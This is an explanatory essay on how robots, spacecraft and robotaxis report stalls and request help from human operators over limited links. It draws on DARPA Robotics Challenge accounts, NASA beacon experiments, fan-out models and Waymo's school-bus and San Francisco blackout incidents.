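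This differs from ordinary situation awareness. Suppose a sheet of plastic hangs across the pump hall and the robot's software has classified it as a wall. An operator who sees the plastic on camera understands the surroundings correctly, but may not know why the robot has stopped. If the map shows the supposed wall, the reason is obvious. If the operator can also delete the wall, the robot can plan a new route without anyone having to drive it.

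Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the idea with 20 people and a simulated robot that cleared land mines but sometimes mistook stones for mines or missed threats. Each person used one of five versions of the interface. With every version, people correctly answered all the questions about what was really there, such as whether an object was a rock or a mine. When asked how the robot had classified the object, people using the most basic version got few answers right, while those who could see the robot's labels and the threats it had detected were almost always right.

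People also finished the job faster with the two most complete versions than with the two most basic ones. But only about four people used each version, and the more complete versions gave them more control as well as more information, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from understanding alone. The most complete version let users adjust the rule that separated stones from mines. Most did so on the first simulated day, and after that the robot classified the objects correctly, whereas correcting a single label would have fixed only one object.

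### Information needs change during a mission

The robot should not show everything all the time, because the operator's attention is limited and their needs change. All 16 people in the CSIRO interviews agreed that the awareness they needed varied during a mission. Fourteen said it depended on how difficult or critical the task was. Five said they needed less as the mission went on, because by then they knew what to expect. Operators with several robots wanted an overview of each, not the details.

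Senaratne and colleagues describe the right amount of awareness as a range that shifts over time. Operators can know too little, reach the right level too late, hold wrong information, or know more than they need, which wastes effort. The interviews support the first three problems much better than the fourth, because nobody gave a specific example of knowing too much.

Nine of the 16 wanted to be able to ask a robot why it was doing something. Some added that explanations must be brief when time is short, because a discussion could cause the task to fail. For the pump hall, this suggests that the robot should send a short message first, with the motor readings and images one click away.

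The message also has to reach someone who is looking elsewhere. One operator was slow to notice a visual warning about a low battery, and another missed a pop-up from a robot that was waiting for new sandpaper. Eleven of the 16 operators described sound alerts in their current systems, but these work poorly in noisy places, and people start to ignore them if there are too many. The operators suggested replacing beeps with short phrases such as "low battery going home", and skipping the sound if the operator has already seen the warning. Fourteen of the 16 worked in robotics research or engineering, so people with less training may need plainer messages than these operators asked for.

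### When the operator gives the wrong answer

A robot can request help at the right time and still do the wrong thing because the person who answers makes a mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account of case HWY26FH007, describes an example from Austin, Texas. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car stopped. Its software sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

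The car's software did much of what a designer would want by stopping and asking a specific question before moving. But "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and nothing in the wording indicated that the car would drive on after that answer. Four vehicles had also passed the bus while the car waited, which could have made the scene look like ordinary traffic. Any of these factors might have contributed, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not describe what the agent could see.

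All seven companies that replied to Senator Markey claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office argues that this case casts doubt on the claim. The software may also have little basis for rejecting an answer, because it asks when it can't settle the question itself. Methods such as KnowNo have the same weakness, because their promised success rate assumes that the person chooses correctly.

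The software can still weigh the answer against what it had already detected. Suppose that it puts the chance of active signals at 90%, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

or about one in three, which is far too high to drive past children. A second "No" from an agent who judged the scene independently would bring it down to about 2%. Even that may be too high, as waiting costs a minute or so and passing wrongly could kill someone. The car should need much stronger evidence to go than to stay, and it could simply wait until the stop arms fold in.

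Some of Waymo's earlier school bus violations came from its software, not from wrong answers. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Cars that had stopped or slowed for a bus sometimes moved off again because the software concluded that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

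Most of the violations came after that update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out why. How many of the later cases involved a remote agent is not yet clear. Clearer questions and better-trained agents could prevent a repeat of the January mistake, but they would not help when a car's software wrongly determines that it should move and does so without contacting an agent.

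## How much can a robot report over a slow or broken link?

Robots in collapsed buildings, mines and deep space often have links that are too slow for video or that fail for minutes at a time. But reporting a problem such as a jammed track takes so little data that a robot can often still do it when it can't send video.

### What a slow link can carry

The time needed to send something is its size in bits divided by the bandwidth. There are eight bits in a byte, so a link of 9,600 bits per second gives these times:

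| Data | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Status message | 50 bytes | 0.04 seconds |
| Still picture | 30 kilobytes | 25 seconds |
| One second of video at 2 megabits per second | 250 kilobytes | 208 seconds |

The robot could send 600 status messages in the time it takes to send one picture, and live video would need about 208 times the available bandwidth. Each message also needs addressing data, which on the internet usually adds at least 28 bytes. With those 28 bytes, the 50-byte message takes 0.065 seconds to send.

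Fifty bytes can hold the time, the robot's position, codes for its state and the likely cause, and a dozen or so readings. The operator's computer can turn the codes back into sentences. Even written out in full, the pump-hall robot's message about the cable is about 450 characters long and would take 0.4 seconds to send.

The order in which the software sends data also matters. If it finishes each item before starting the next, a warning that comes up just after a picture has started sending will wait 25 seconds. If it splits the picture into 500-byte pieces and sends urgent messages between them, the warning will wait at most about 0.4 seconds.

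In the pump hall, the robot should first report that it has stopped, then send the readings that point to a cause, and then send a picture. It could start with the small part of the picture that shows the cable and send the rest if the operator asks. Full logs and recorded video can wait for a better connection.

The operator needs motor current and track speed readings even on a fast link, because live video from the robot's forward-facing camera would not show whether the track had jammed or the motor had lost power. The two readings distinguish these faults and fit in four bytes. A single bit can show whether someone has pressed the emergency stop.

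### The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals

DARPA, the US military's research agency, deliberately degraded the link between the robots and their operators in the finals of its Robotics Challenge on 5 and 6 June 2015. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks based on disaster response, such as driving a car, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. The operators sat about a quarter of a mile away.

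IWL, the company that supplied the network emulators, describes a slow link and a fast one in *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*. The slow link was always on and carried up to 9,600 bits per second in both directions. A short test message typically took 1.25 seconds to go out and come back.

The fast link carried up to 300 megabits per second from the robot to the operators. It worked continuously outdoors, but once the robot entered the mock building, the link opened for only one second at a time, with blackouts of up to 30 seconds in between. The blackouts grew shorter during the run and stopped after 45 minutes. Teams did not know in advance when the blackouts would occur.

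A one-second burst could carry 37.5 megabytes, while the slow link could carry only 36 kilobytes during a 30-second blackout. NimbRo, a team from the University of Bonn, used the bursts for information that stayed much the same, such as a 3D map of the surroundings, and the slow link for whatever changed from second to second. According to *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), the operators received one small packet every second over the slow link, with these average contents:

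| Data | Bits |
|---|---|
| Camera picture, 160 by 120 pixels | 6,000 |
| Joint positions | 736 |
| Status of the robot's base | 472 |
| Outlines of objects near the hand, from the laser scanner | 250 |
| Position and orientation | 136 |
| Sound level at the right hand | 8 |
| **Total** | **7,602** |

The picture took up 79% of the packet, although it was tiny and came from only one camera at a time. The base status included the state of the emergency stop, the temperature of the hottest motor and information about the robot's balance. The sound level took only eight bits, but it let the operators easily tell whether they had switched on the drill.

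The operators' screen combined both streams, using the robot's latest position to place the 3D data from the last burst. This works well while the surroundings stay still, but anything that moved after the burst would appear in its old place.

Other teams compressed a full set of pictures and 3D data until it took a third of a second to send, then sent three sets a second so that at least one would get through in each burst. Some sent small probe packets until a burst began, then used the slow link to tell the robot to start sending. This method worked only if they kept the slow link clear.

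IWL noticed that the more successful robots tended to use the least data, and took this as a sign of greater autonomy. This was an impression from the network control room, and the best teams may have been better at everything. Norton, Ober and colleagues compared teams' interfaces with their results more systematically in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017). They found that combining data from several sensors helped, as did balancing the operator's abilities with the robot's.

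### Operator errors and early detection

*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own accounts of what went wrong. All of the top six teams made major operator errors, which led to a fall, a failed task, a long delay or a reset, in which people had to help the robot. Trying to work quickly caused problems for the operators, but there was no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast. Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest thinking that the robots were the main problem, but came away thinking that it was the operators.

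The accounts were voluntary, so they can't show what share of all failures operators caused. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that operator errors also made up a significant fraction of the winning team's mistakes in the first two events of a later DARPA contest. The team blamed pressure, too little practice and having to control several robots through several computers. It improved the interface before the final.

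Atkeson's team, WPI-CMU, tried to catch errors early. It used Atlas, a two-legged robot that could easily fall. A link with a 1.25-second round trip is too slow for an operator to catch a falling robot, so software on the robot itself had to detect the danger. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, describe a warning based on the "corrected capture point", which estimates where the robot's balance is heading:

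x_c = x + v × √(z / g) + Δ

Here x is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, v its horizontal speed, z its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. Δ corrects for errors in the model and outside forces, such as a wall pushing back on the robot's hand. If the centre of mass is 1 metre up and moving forwards at 0.1 metres per second, the second term adds about 3 cm to x_c. When x_c left a safe region between and under the feet while the robot was working with its hands, the robot stopped its current movement and held its pose, while its balance control kept running.

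Warnings based only on the position of the centre of mass usually came too late, because they did not account for speed. Measurements of the centre of pressure under the feet were noisy and caused too many false alarms.

The warning twice saved the robot from falling at the finals. In one case, its right forearm failed as it began to cut the wall. The drill wedged itself in the wall and pushed the robot backwards, but the software froze the robot, which gave the operator enough time to recover it despite the slow link.

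The operators noticed without an automatic warning when the robot put a foot down badly across two cinder blocks, and they stopped it. Each step took four seconds, which gave them more time to react than a faster walk would have. WPI-CMU was the only team that tried every task without a fall or a reset, but its caution also slowed it down, and its first run finished only about 30 seconds before the time limit. With only one team's success to go on, we can't separate the effect of the warning from that of walking slowly.

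Atkeson and colleagues wanted robots to have as many sensors as possible but to show operators as little information as possible. They suggested that the best interface might be a large green "go" button and an even larger red "STOP" button. That would suit an operator under time pressure, but it would not show why a robot had stopped.

Humanoid robots can now do more between commands, so a slow link limits them less. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* describes a 2024 test in which disturbances interrupted a robot five times as it opened a door, and it tried again each time until it succeeded. An operator on a slow link would not need to command each attempt, but would still need to know how many the robot had made, a count that fits in one byte.

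### Why silence is ambiguous

During its second run, WPI-CMU's robot was standing in front of the stairs, where the fast link should have worked continuously, when the team lost all contact with it for at least six minutes. That was 12 times as long as the longest planned blackout. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that they should have planned for worse conditions than the rules described, for example by letting the robot start its next task without the operators.

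Silence can mean that the robot or the link has failed. If the robot sends messages only when something is wrong, silence can also mean that all is well.

*Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, a report by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes this weakness in a plan for a space telescope called SIRTF. Controllers were going to contact the telescope every 12 hours. Under the proposal, they would also listen for a distress signal every two hours, which could have cut the longest wait to learn of a problem from 12 hours to two. But the telescope would send this signal only if it had a problem, so if nothing arrived, controllers could not tell whether it was healthy or too badly damaged to transmit.

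A heartbeat, a short message that the robot sends at fixed intervals, removes much of this ambiguity. Since the operator knows when each beat is due, a missing beat is evidence of trouble. Suppose the pump-hall robot sends one beat a second, the link loses 10% of beats independently, and the operator's computer raises an alarm after four missed beats in a row. If the robot fails just after sending a beat, the fourth missed beat is due four seconds later, and the alarm follows after a small allowance for latency.

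The chance that the link loses any given run of four beats is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. That sounds rare, but the robot sends 86,400 beats a day. A false alarm starts when one beat arrives and the next four don't, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.0001 at each position, or about eight times a day. Each extra missed beat that the alarm requires adds a second to the detection time and cuts the false alarms to a tenth. With six missed beats, there would be about one false alarm every 13 days.

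Losses on a real link are often not independent, and this calculation fails when they come in bursts. A robot that drives behind a thick wall may lose every message until it comes out again. Suppose the link still loses 10% of beats on average, but loses them all in one ten-second gap every 100 seconds. Each gap sets off the alarm, so there are 864 false alarms a day instead of eight, and raising the limit from four beats to six makes no difference.

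The designer therefore needs to know how long the gaps last as well as how many messages the link loses. At the DARPA finals, an alarm based on the fast link would have needed a time limit of more than 30 seconds to avoid going off during the longest planned blackouts. A heartbeat on the slow link could have used a much shorter limit. Sending heartbeats over two different links also helps, unless the same wall blocks both.

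A missing heartbeat shows that something has failed, but not whether it was the robot or the link. If a radio relay in the pump hall sends its own beats and only the robot's beats stop, the fault lies with the robot or its connection to the relay. Numbering the beats helps identify the cause once they resume. If beat 500 follows beat 470 after a 30-second gap, the robot kept running and the link lost 29 beats. If the count has gone back to 1, the robot's computer restarted.

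A robot can keep sending regular heartbeats after it has stopped doing its job. With a cable round its track, the pump-hall robot would still send a beat every second. The same could happen after its navigation software crashed, if a separate program sent the beats. Each beat should therefore include the time at which the robot last made progress. A 50-byte status message every second would serve as the heartbeat and report that time, using only about 4% of the slow link, or 6.5% with addressing data.

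The robot should repeat each warning until the operator acknowledges it. If it sends each warning only once on a link that loses 10% of messages, one warning in ten never arrives. DeCoste and colleagues suggested a similar approach for alerting the human team, in which a computer contacts the members on a list in turn until one confirms receipt.

### Four tones from Deep Space 1

NASA tested a far slower form of status report on Deep Space 1, a spacecraft it launched in October 1998 to try out new technology. Large antennas that can receive detailed data from deep space are expensive and in heavy demand, so engineers contact many spacecraft only occasionally.

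When contact is infrequent, a spacecraft can also have an unreported stall. Deep Space 1's ion engine produced weak thrust, so it had to run for much of the journey. If such an engine stopped just after a scheduled contact, the engineers might not find out for a week or more. Losing more than a few weeks of thrust would have made Deep Space 1 miss its target asteroid.

In the beacon experiment, software on board judged the spacecraft's condition and chose one of four radio tones:

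| Signal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **Nominal** | Everything is working as expected. |
| **Interesting** | Something unusual but not urgent has happened. Make contact when convenient. |
| **Important** | Make contact within a certain time, or the spacecraft's condition could get worse or data could be lost. |
| **Urgent** | A critical part has failed and the spacecraft needs help immediately. |
| **No tone** | The beacon is off, the antenna is not pointing at Earth, or a fault has prevented transmission. |

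The "nominal" tone works as a very slow heartbeat. The spacecraft was due to send some tone at a scheduled time, so a missing tone was informative, unlike the silence in the SIRTF plan.

Four possible tones carry two bits of information. The designers aimed to detect very faint tones by listening for up to 1,000 seconds. The receiver divided this time into short intervals, corrected for drift in the signal's frequency and added the results so that the tone stood out from the noise. It then chose the strongest of the four candidates, or reported "no signal" if that one was below a threshold. Smaller antennas could receive the signal because it did not have to carry detailed data.

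In three tests in April 1999, the craft's own software sent a tone, and the engineer on the ground did not know which one to expect. The receiver identified the tone correctly each time. Other tests failed or only partly succeeded, for reasons such as strong wind at the antenna and frequency predictions that were off by several kilohertz. In regular use, such problems could make a healthy spacecraft look silent.

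The most important signal, the "urgent" tone, was never tested in real use. The designers meant it to go out automatically when a fault forced the spacecraft into standby mode, but nobody enabled that software. The experiment therefore showed that tones could reach Earth and that the spacecraft's software could choose one, but not that the system would report a real emergency.

The software also raised false alarms. It checked its sensors every second, far more often than the spacecraft sent data to Earth, so it detected brief changes that engineers had never seen. When the spacecraft turned to take navigation pictures, some temperature and power readings went harmlessly outside their normal range. The engineers changed the software to apply different limits during these turns. A robot's alarms may also need different limits for different conditions, since a motor current that is normal on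 a ramp could mean a jam on a flat floor.

After a tone had prompted the engineers to book a large antenna, the spacecraft was to send a summary of events since the last contact. It would then send detailed readings from around the time of each anomaly, both from the sensor that had gone out of range and from related sensors, followed by routine data. For the pump-hall robot, the equivalent of the detailed readings would be the motor readings from the minute before the track jammed. These could show whether the resistance rose gradually, as when a track drags a cable, or suddenly.

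DeCoste and colleagues estimated that tones could cut the monthly cost of antenna time for Deep Space 1 from $29,198 to $10,950 by replacing some longer contacts. The spacecraft used the tones almost every week from June 1999 to May 2000. According to Science@NASA (2007), New Horizons later used an eight-tone version on its nine-year journey to Pluto, and its typical weekly signal meant only that the craft was working normally.

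### Latency in driverless taxis

Driverless taxis normally have enough bandwidth for video, so the delay on the link has attracted more attention. In its 2026 report on seven companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published these one-way latencies, with a dash where a company gave no figure:

| Company | Average, one way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
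| Waymo | 150 ms (US staff), 250 ms (staff abroad) | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Apart from Motional's faster return path, the averages range from 100 to 300 milliseconds, though they may not be strictly comparable. Waymo describes its figures as medians, so half of its messages take longer, and a median doesn't measure rare long delays. A "worst case" could also mean the slowest message ever or the slowest in a thousand. The missing information from Tesla matters most, because its staff can drive the cars remotely.

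The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites 2019 research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. With a delay of 500 milliseconds in each direction, a car at 30 mph would travel more than 13 metres before it received the operator's response, even if the operator reacted instantly.

The danger also depends on which part of the driving the operator controls over the link. At the DARPA finals, WPI-CMU's operators had to have their robot drive a small vehicle. Atkeson and colleagues report that the operators could steer easily even with considerable delay, but found it hard to control the speed by commanding the robot to press the accelerator. The team left speed control to software on the robot, which measured the vehicle's speed with cameras and kept it slow and steady. This worked on both days, but the course was simple and had no ordinary traffic.

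In remote assistance, the car does the steering and braking, so latency does not delay its reaction to a child running into the road. The main risk is that the operator's answer is out of date when it arrives. The age of the information behind it is

t_down + t_answer + t_up

where t_answer is the time that the operator takes to study the scene and reply. Suppose that this is 8 seconds. With Waymo's figures, and the same delay in both directions, the information is 8.3 seconds old when the answer comes from the United States and 8.5 seconds old when it comes from abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats the longer delay as a serious risk of using staff overseas, but in this example it adds only 0.2 seconds. A car that is waiting safely loses almost nothing, while a lot can change in traffic during the other eight seconds. For this reason, an answer such as "the lane is clear"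 should expire after a short time.

No research or federal standard has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous, according to the same report. Senator Edward J. Markey has announced legislation that would set standards for it, according to his office's release of the findings. A limit on latency would suit remote driving. For remote assistance, a limit on the total age of the information would also cover the operator's thinking time, usually the longest part of the delay.

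## What happens when one operator looks after many robots?

Giving each robot its own operator would save little labour, so companies want one person to look after several robots, or several dozen. How many one person can manage depends on how long each robot works well alone, how long it takes to help one, and how long a robot in trouble waits for help to begin. An operator who takes eight seconds to answer one robot makes every other robot in the queue wait eight seconds longer.

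### Neglect time and fan-out

The usual starting point is neglect time, from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They expect a robot's performance to fall the longer its operator ignores it, and neglect time is how long it takes to fall below an acceptable level. Their example is a simple robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The same robot has a longer neglect time in an open field than in a wood.

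Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get the robot working properly again. Fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can look after effectively, is then

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

where NT is neglect time and IT interaction time. If a robot works alone for 240 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, fan-out is 13. While one robot works alone, the operator has time to help 12 others.

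Thirteen robots is an upper limit, because it leaves the operator no spare time and assumes that the robots need help one after another, never at the same time. In several earlier studies, people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. That limit would allow nine robots in this example. Olsen and Goodrich also expect each interaction to take longer as the number of robots grows, since the operator has to remember what every robot was doing.

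A longer neglect time doesn't always mean a better robot. Driving more slowly lengthens it, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Neglect time can also be hard to measure, because a robot driving into a dead end may be getting closer to its goal and so appear to be doing well.

The operator's behaviour also affects the measured neglect time. Someone who distrusts a robot steps in sooner, which shortens it even though the robot hasn't changed. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, attributes the overly optimistic predictions of older fan-out models to this mixture of robot capability and human behaviour.

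### Robots that wait unnoticed

The formula assumes that help begins as soon as a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time, WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. An unreported stall causes the second kind of wait. If the robots in the example wait unnoticed for 40 seconds each time, fan-out falls from 13 to 5.

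| Neglect time | Interaction time | Unnoticed waiting | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 s | 20 s | 0 s | 13 |
| 240 s | 20 s | 40 s | 5 |
| 240 s | 10 s | 40 s | 5.8 |
| 480 s | 20 s | 40 s | 9 |

In this example, doubling the time that the robots can work alone raises the fan-out from 5 to 9, while removing the unnoticed waiting through better reporting raises it from 5 to 13.

The formula counts all waiting time as operator time. That is reasonable if the operator is idle and unaware of the problem, but it overcounts the operator's time if they are helping another robot. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a cautious upper limit, not a prediction.

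In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Time spent waiting for the operator to notice that a drone needed help averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds of queueing and 82 seconds while the operator worked out a solution and sent it. These unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. In the harder sessions, counting the waits lowered the predicted fan-out (the number of robots one operator can handle) by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped the operator.

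Even the most automated version lowered it by 36%. In that version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. People using it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they failed to notice drones that needed them.

Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. The researchers also assumed that inactive operators were unaware of a drone's problem, but an operator could have been thinking about the problem without touching the controls.

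### Watching every robot or waiting for calls

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If an agent tried to watch 43 cars by looking at each camera feed for five seconds in turn, it would take almost two minutes on average before the agent looked at a car that had stalled. Even then, a brief look at a still picture is weak evidence of a fault.

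Waymo's agents wait for the cars to call them instead. If each call takes 20 seconds, an agent can answer three a minute, and 70 agents can answer at most

70 × 3 = 210 calls a minute

This would let each of the 3,000 cars call about once every 14 minutes. The maximum call rate is probably lower, since the 70 people include the team that deals with collisions and the emergency services.

An operator may still miss a stalled car that doesn't request help. Suppose that 95% of stalled cars send a request at once, and the other 5% stand for 30 minutes until a rider or a police officer phones the company. The average delay before the operator learns of a stall is 90 seconds, slightly shorter than if the operator looked at 43 feeds in turn, but one stalled car in 20 is stuck for half an hour. If a central computer raised an alert whenever a car had stood still for two minutes without an open request,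 the average would drop to six seconds.

Companies describe several kinds of monitoring, but not quite an alarm for silent stalls. Waymo's support staff contact riders when the car's software detects an interrupted trip, which does not help if the software misses the problem. Aurora says that a truck that asks for help and gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway, but the truck must first have detected that it needed help. May Mobility has a security centre that continuously monitors data from its vehicles for cyberattacks. The companies may also have alarms for silent stalls that they haven't described.

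Waymo has much of the data for an alarm that flags unreported stalls, because it can count stops of two minutes or more. However, it told California's regulator that without an expert's review it can't always determine whether a stopped car needed help. Some of those cars are in traffic, so a simple timer would raise many false alarms.

### Alarms and queues in experiments

Alarms help operators find failed robots sooner. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues had 30 people each supervise six simulated robots searching an office building for victims. When a robot failed, the operator had to drive it to the next point on its route. Each person worked for 15 minutes with no alarms, 15 with all alarms displayed, and 15 with alarms shown one at a time in order of arrival.

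Failed robots waited a total of 1,210 seconds for the operator to select them when there were no alarms, 1,120 seconds when alarms were shown one at a time, and 933 seconds when all alarms were shown. Only the difference between no alarms and all alarms was clearly significant. Even with all alarms shown, the wait averaged more than two and a half minutes per robot, since an operator who is busy elsewhere can't respond right away. The number of victims found did not change significantly.

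In a second experiment, another 30 people supervised eight robots whose failures took different amounts of time to fix. This time one version showed only the alarm for the quickest repair, a rule that gets the most jobs done in a given time if people follow it perfectly.

| | All alarms shown | Quickest repair first | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
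| Victims missed on camera | 15 | 13 | 11 |

Operators who could see every alarm fixed the most robots, but they also missed the most victims and were the most frustrated. They may have focused too much on repairs. Showing the quickest repair first was never the worst choice, but it didn't produce the gain that queueing theory predicted. Lewis and colleagues suggest that operators lose efficiency when a system chooses the next robot for them, partly because they have to reorient themselves in an unfamiliar part of the building.

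Putting the quickest repair first can also be dangerous when some robots are in worse places than others. Suppose that one car needs a 20-second answer in a car park and another needs 120 seconds of help in a fast lane, where each second of delay does ten times as much harm. Helping the car in the car park first gives a total harm of

1 × 20 + 10 × 140 = 1,420

while helping the car in the fast lane first gives

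10 × 120 + 1 × 140 = 1,340

The better rule is for the operator to divide each car's harm per second by the time its repair would take, and start with the car that has the highest result. To do this, the operator needs each request to include where the car is standing as well as what it needs.

The alarms in these experiments reported every failure, but real robots won't. *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) tested alarms that missed some failures. Forty-eight people supervised six robots whose software reported either 90% or 50% of failures, and the participants knew it was imperfect.

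When half the failures went unreported, people fixed fewer robots. When the display showed every robot's status, they also selected robots from the camera pictures more often, instead of relying on the status panel. The robots passed fewer victims, presumably because more robots were standing still, but people marked a larger share of the victims who appeared on camera. When the display showed only the quickest repair, the reliability of failure reports made little difference to repairs or to the share of victims marked.

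People seem to go back to watching the robots when they learn that some failures go unreported, which is sensible with six robots but hardly possible with 43. The experiment did not measure how long the unreported failures went unnoticed. It also tested only unreported failures, so it can't show how people would react to many false alarms.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars did send requests for help on 20 December 2025, but its staff could not keep up with them. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco that Saturday, and traffic lights went dark. The utility said the outage became significant at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive.

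Waymo (2026) gave the most detailed account of its response in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. This worked without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose far above normal and agents took longer to answer, which left some cars standing at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

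The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo classed as needing outside help, almost two per car. Congestion or other drivers, not dark signals, caused some of these stops. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, people had to retrieve it. Waymo at first treated the number of stops as confidential, then released it in January.

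At least three of the stationary cars hindered emergency services, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, in its summary of a city hearing in March. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

City staff who tried to report the problem also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The mayor recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that he eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets. The hotline should have given the company a second way to learn about stuck cars, but it became overloaded during the same emergency.

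The cars had technically reported these stalls by sending requests. But until an agent opens a request, no one knows what it contains, so the car that sent it gets no more help than a car that sent nothing.

### Did Waymo have too few agents?

The published figures don't quite fit the explanation that the requests simply exceeded the number of calls the agents could answer. If the cars had asked for confirmation at every one of 7,000 dark signals, and each call had taken 20 seconds, the calls would have added up to about 39 hours of work, which 70 agents could finish in 33 minutes. Even if all 7,000 requests had come in the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended the service, they would have averaged 127 a minute, well below the 210 a minute that the agents could answer.

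Several things could explain the backlog. Calls may have taken much longer than 20 seconds because police were directing traffic by hand at some intersections. The agents were also serving other cities, and there may have been fewer than 70 of them in December. Some cars may have asked more than once about the same intersection. Waymo's filing does not give the number of requests or their length. According to Senator Markey's office (2026), all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their agents intervene.

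Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, wrote *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo had explained the backlog. He speculated that companies sort and assign requests poorly when there are too many, which could make delays spiral beyond what understaffing alone would cause. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If one car can't move until another does, answering the blocked car's request first doesn't help. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025).

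A small change in the number of cars can greatly change the wait. Suppose 30 agents are free to help the blackout area and each call takes a minute, so they answer 30 calls a minute. Each car drives for five minutes between requests. With 180 cars, the agents can just keep up. With 200, each car waits about 40 seconds, and with 300 it waits four minutes. Taking 100 of those 300 cars off the road would cut the wait by five-sixths, which is a good reason to shrink the fleet as soon as a backlog appears.

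### Fewer requests or more staff?

Staffing for an average day would not prevent another backlog. Suppose each of 3,000 cars calls once an hour, independently of the others. The agents then receive 50 calls a minute on average, and by chance alone the rate would rarely go above 70. A rate of 210 would almost certainly require a shared cause, such as a blackout or whatever stopped the cars in Wuhan. A company could keep enough agents for such an event, but most of them would have nothing to do on other days. A legal minimum ratio of staff to cars would have the same drawback if it were high enough to cover a blackout.

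Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout. Its product director told the city hearing in March that cars there no longer need to ask about dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This saves staff time because one decision replaces hundreds of nearly identical answers. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also now triggers an internal alert, which might have given managers most of an hour of extra warning on 20 December before they suspended the service.

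At the same hearing, Waymo said it had also created a system for prioritising problems and given its hotline staff more training. It would not tell the city how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

Asking less often means relying more on the car's own decisions. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and they presumably prevented some mistakes. If a car made a dangerous error at one dark signal in 10,000, and agents caught four out of five of these errors, asking at all of 7,000 crossings would prevent about 0.56 errors. If the most doubtful tenth of crossings contained 90% of the errors, asking only at those would prevent about 0.50, with 700 calls.

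That would be worthwhile, but only if the software can recognise which crossings are doubtful. An intersection with dark traffic lights is not a four-way stop when a police officer is waving traffic through. A car that no longer asks the operator about dark lights in general still needs to notice the officer, and either follow the officer's signals or call for help.

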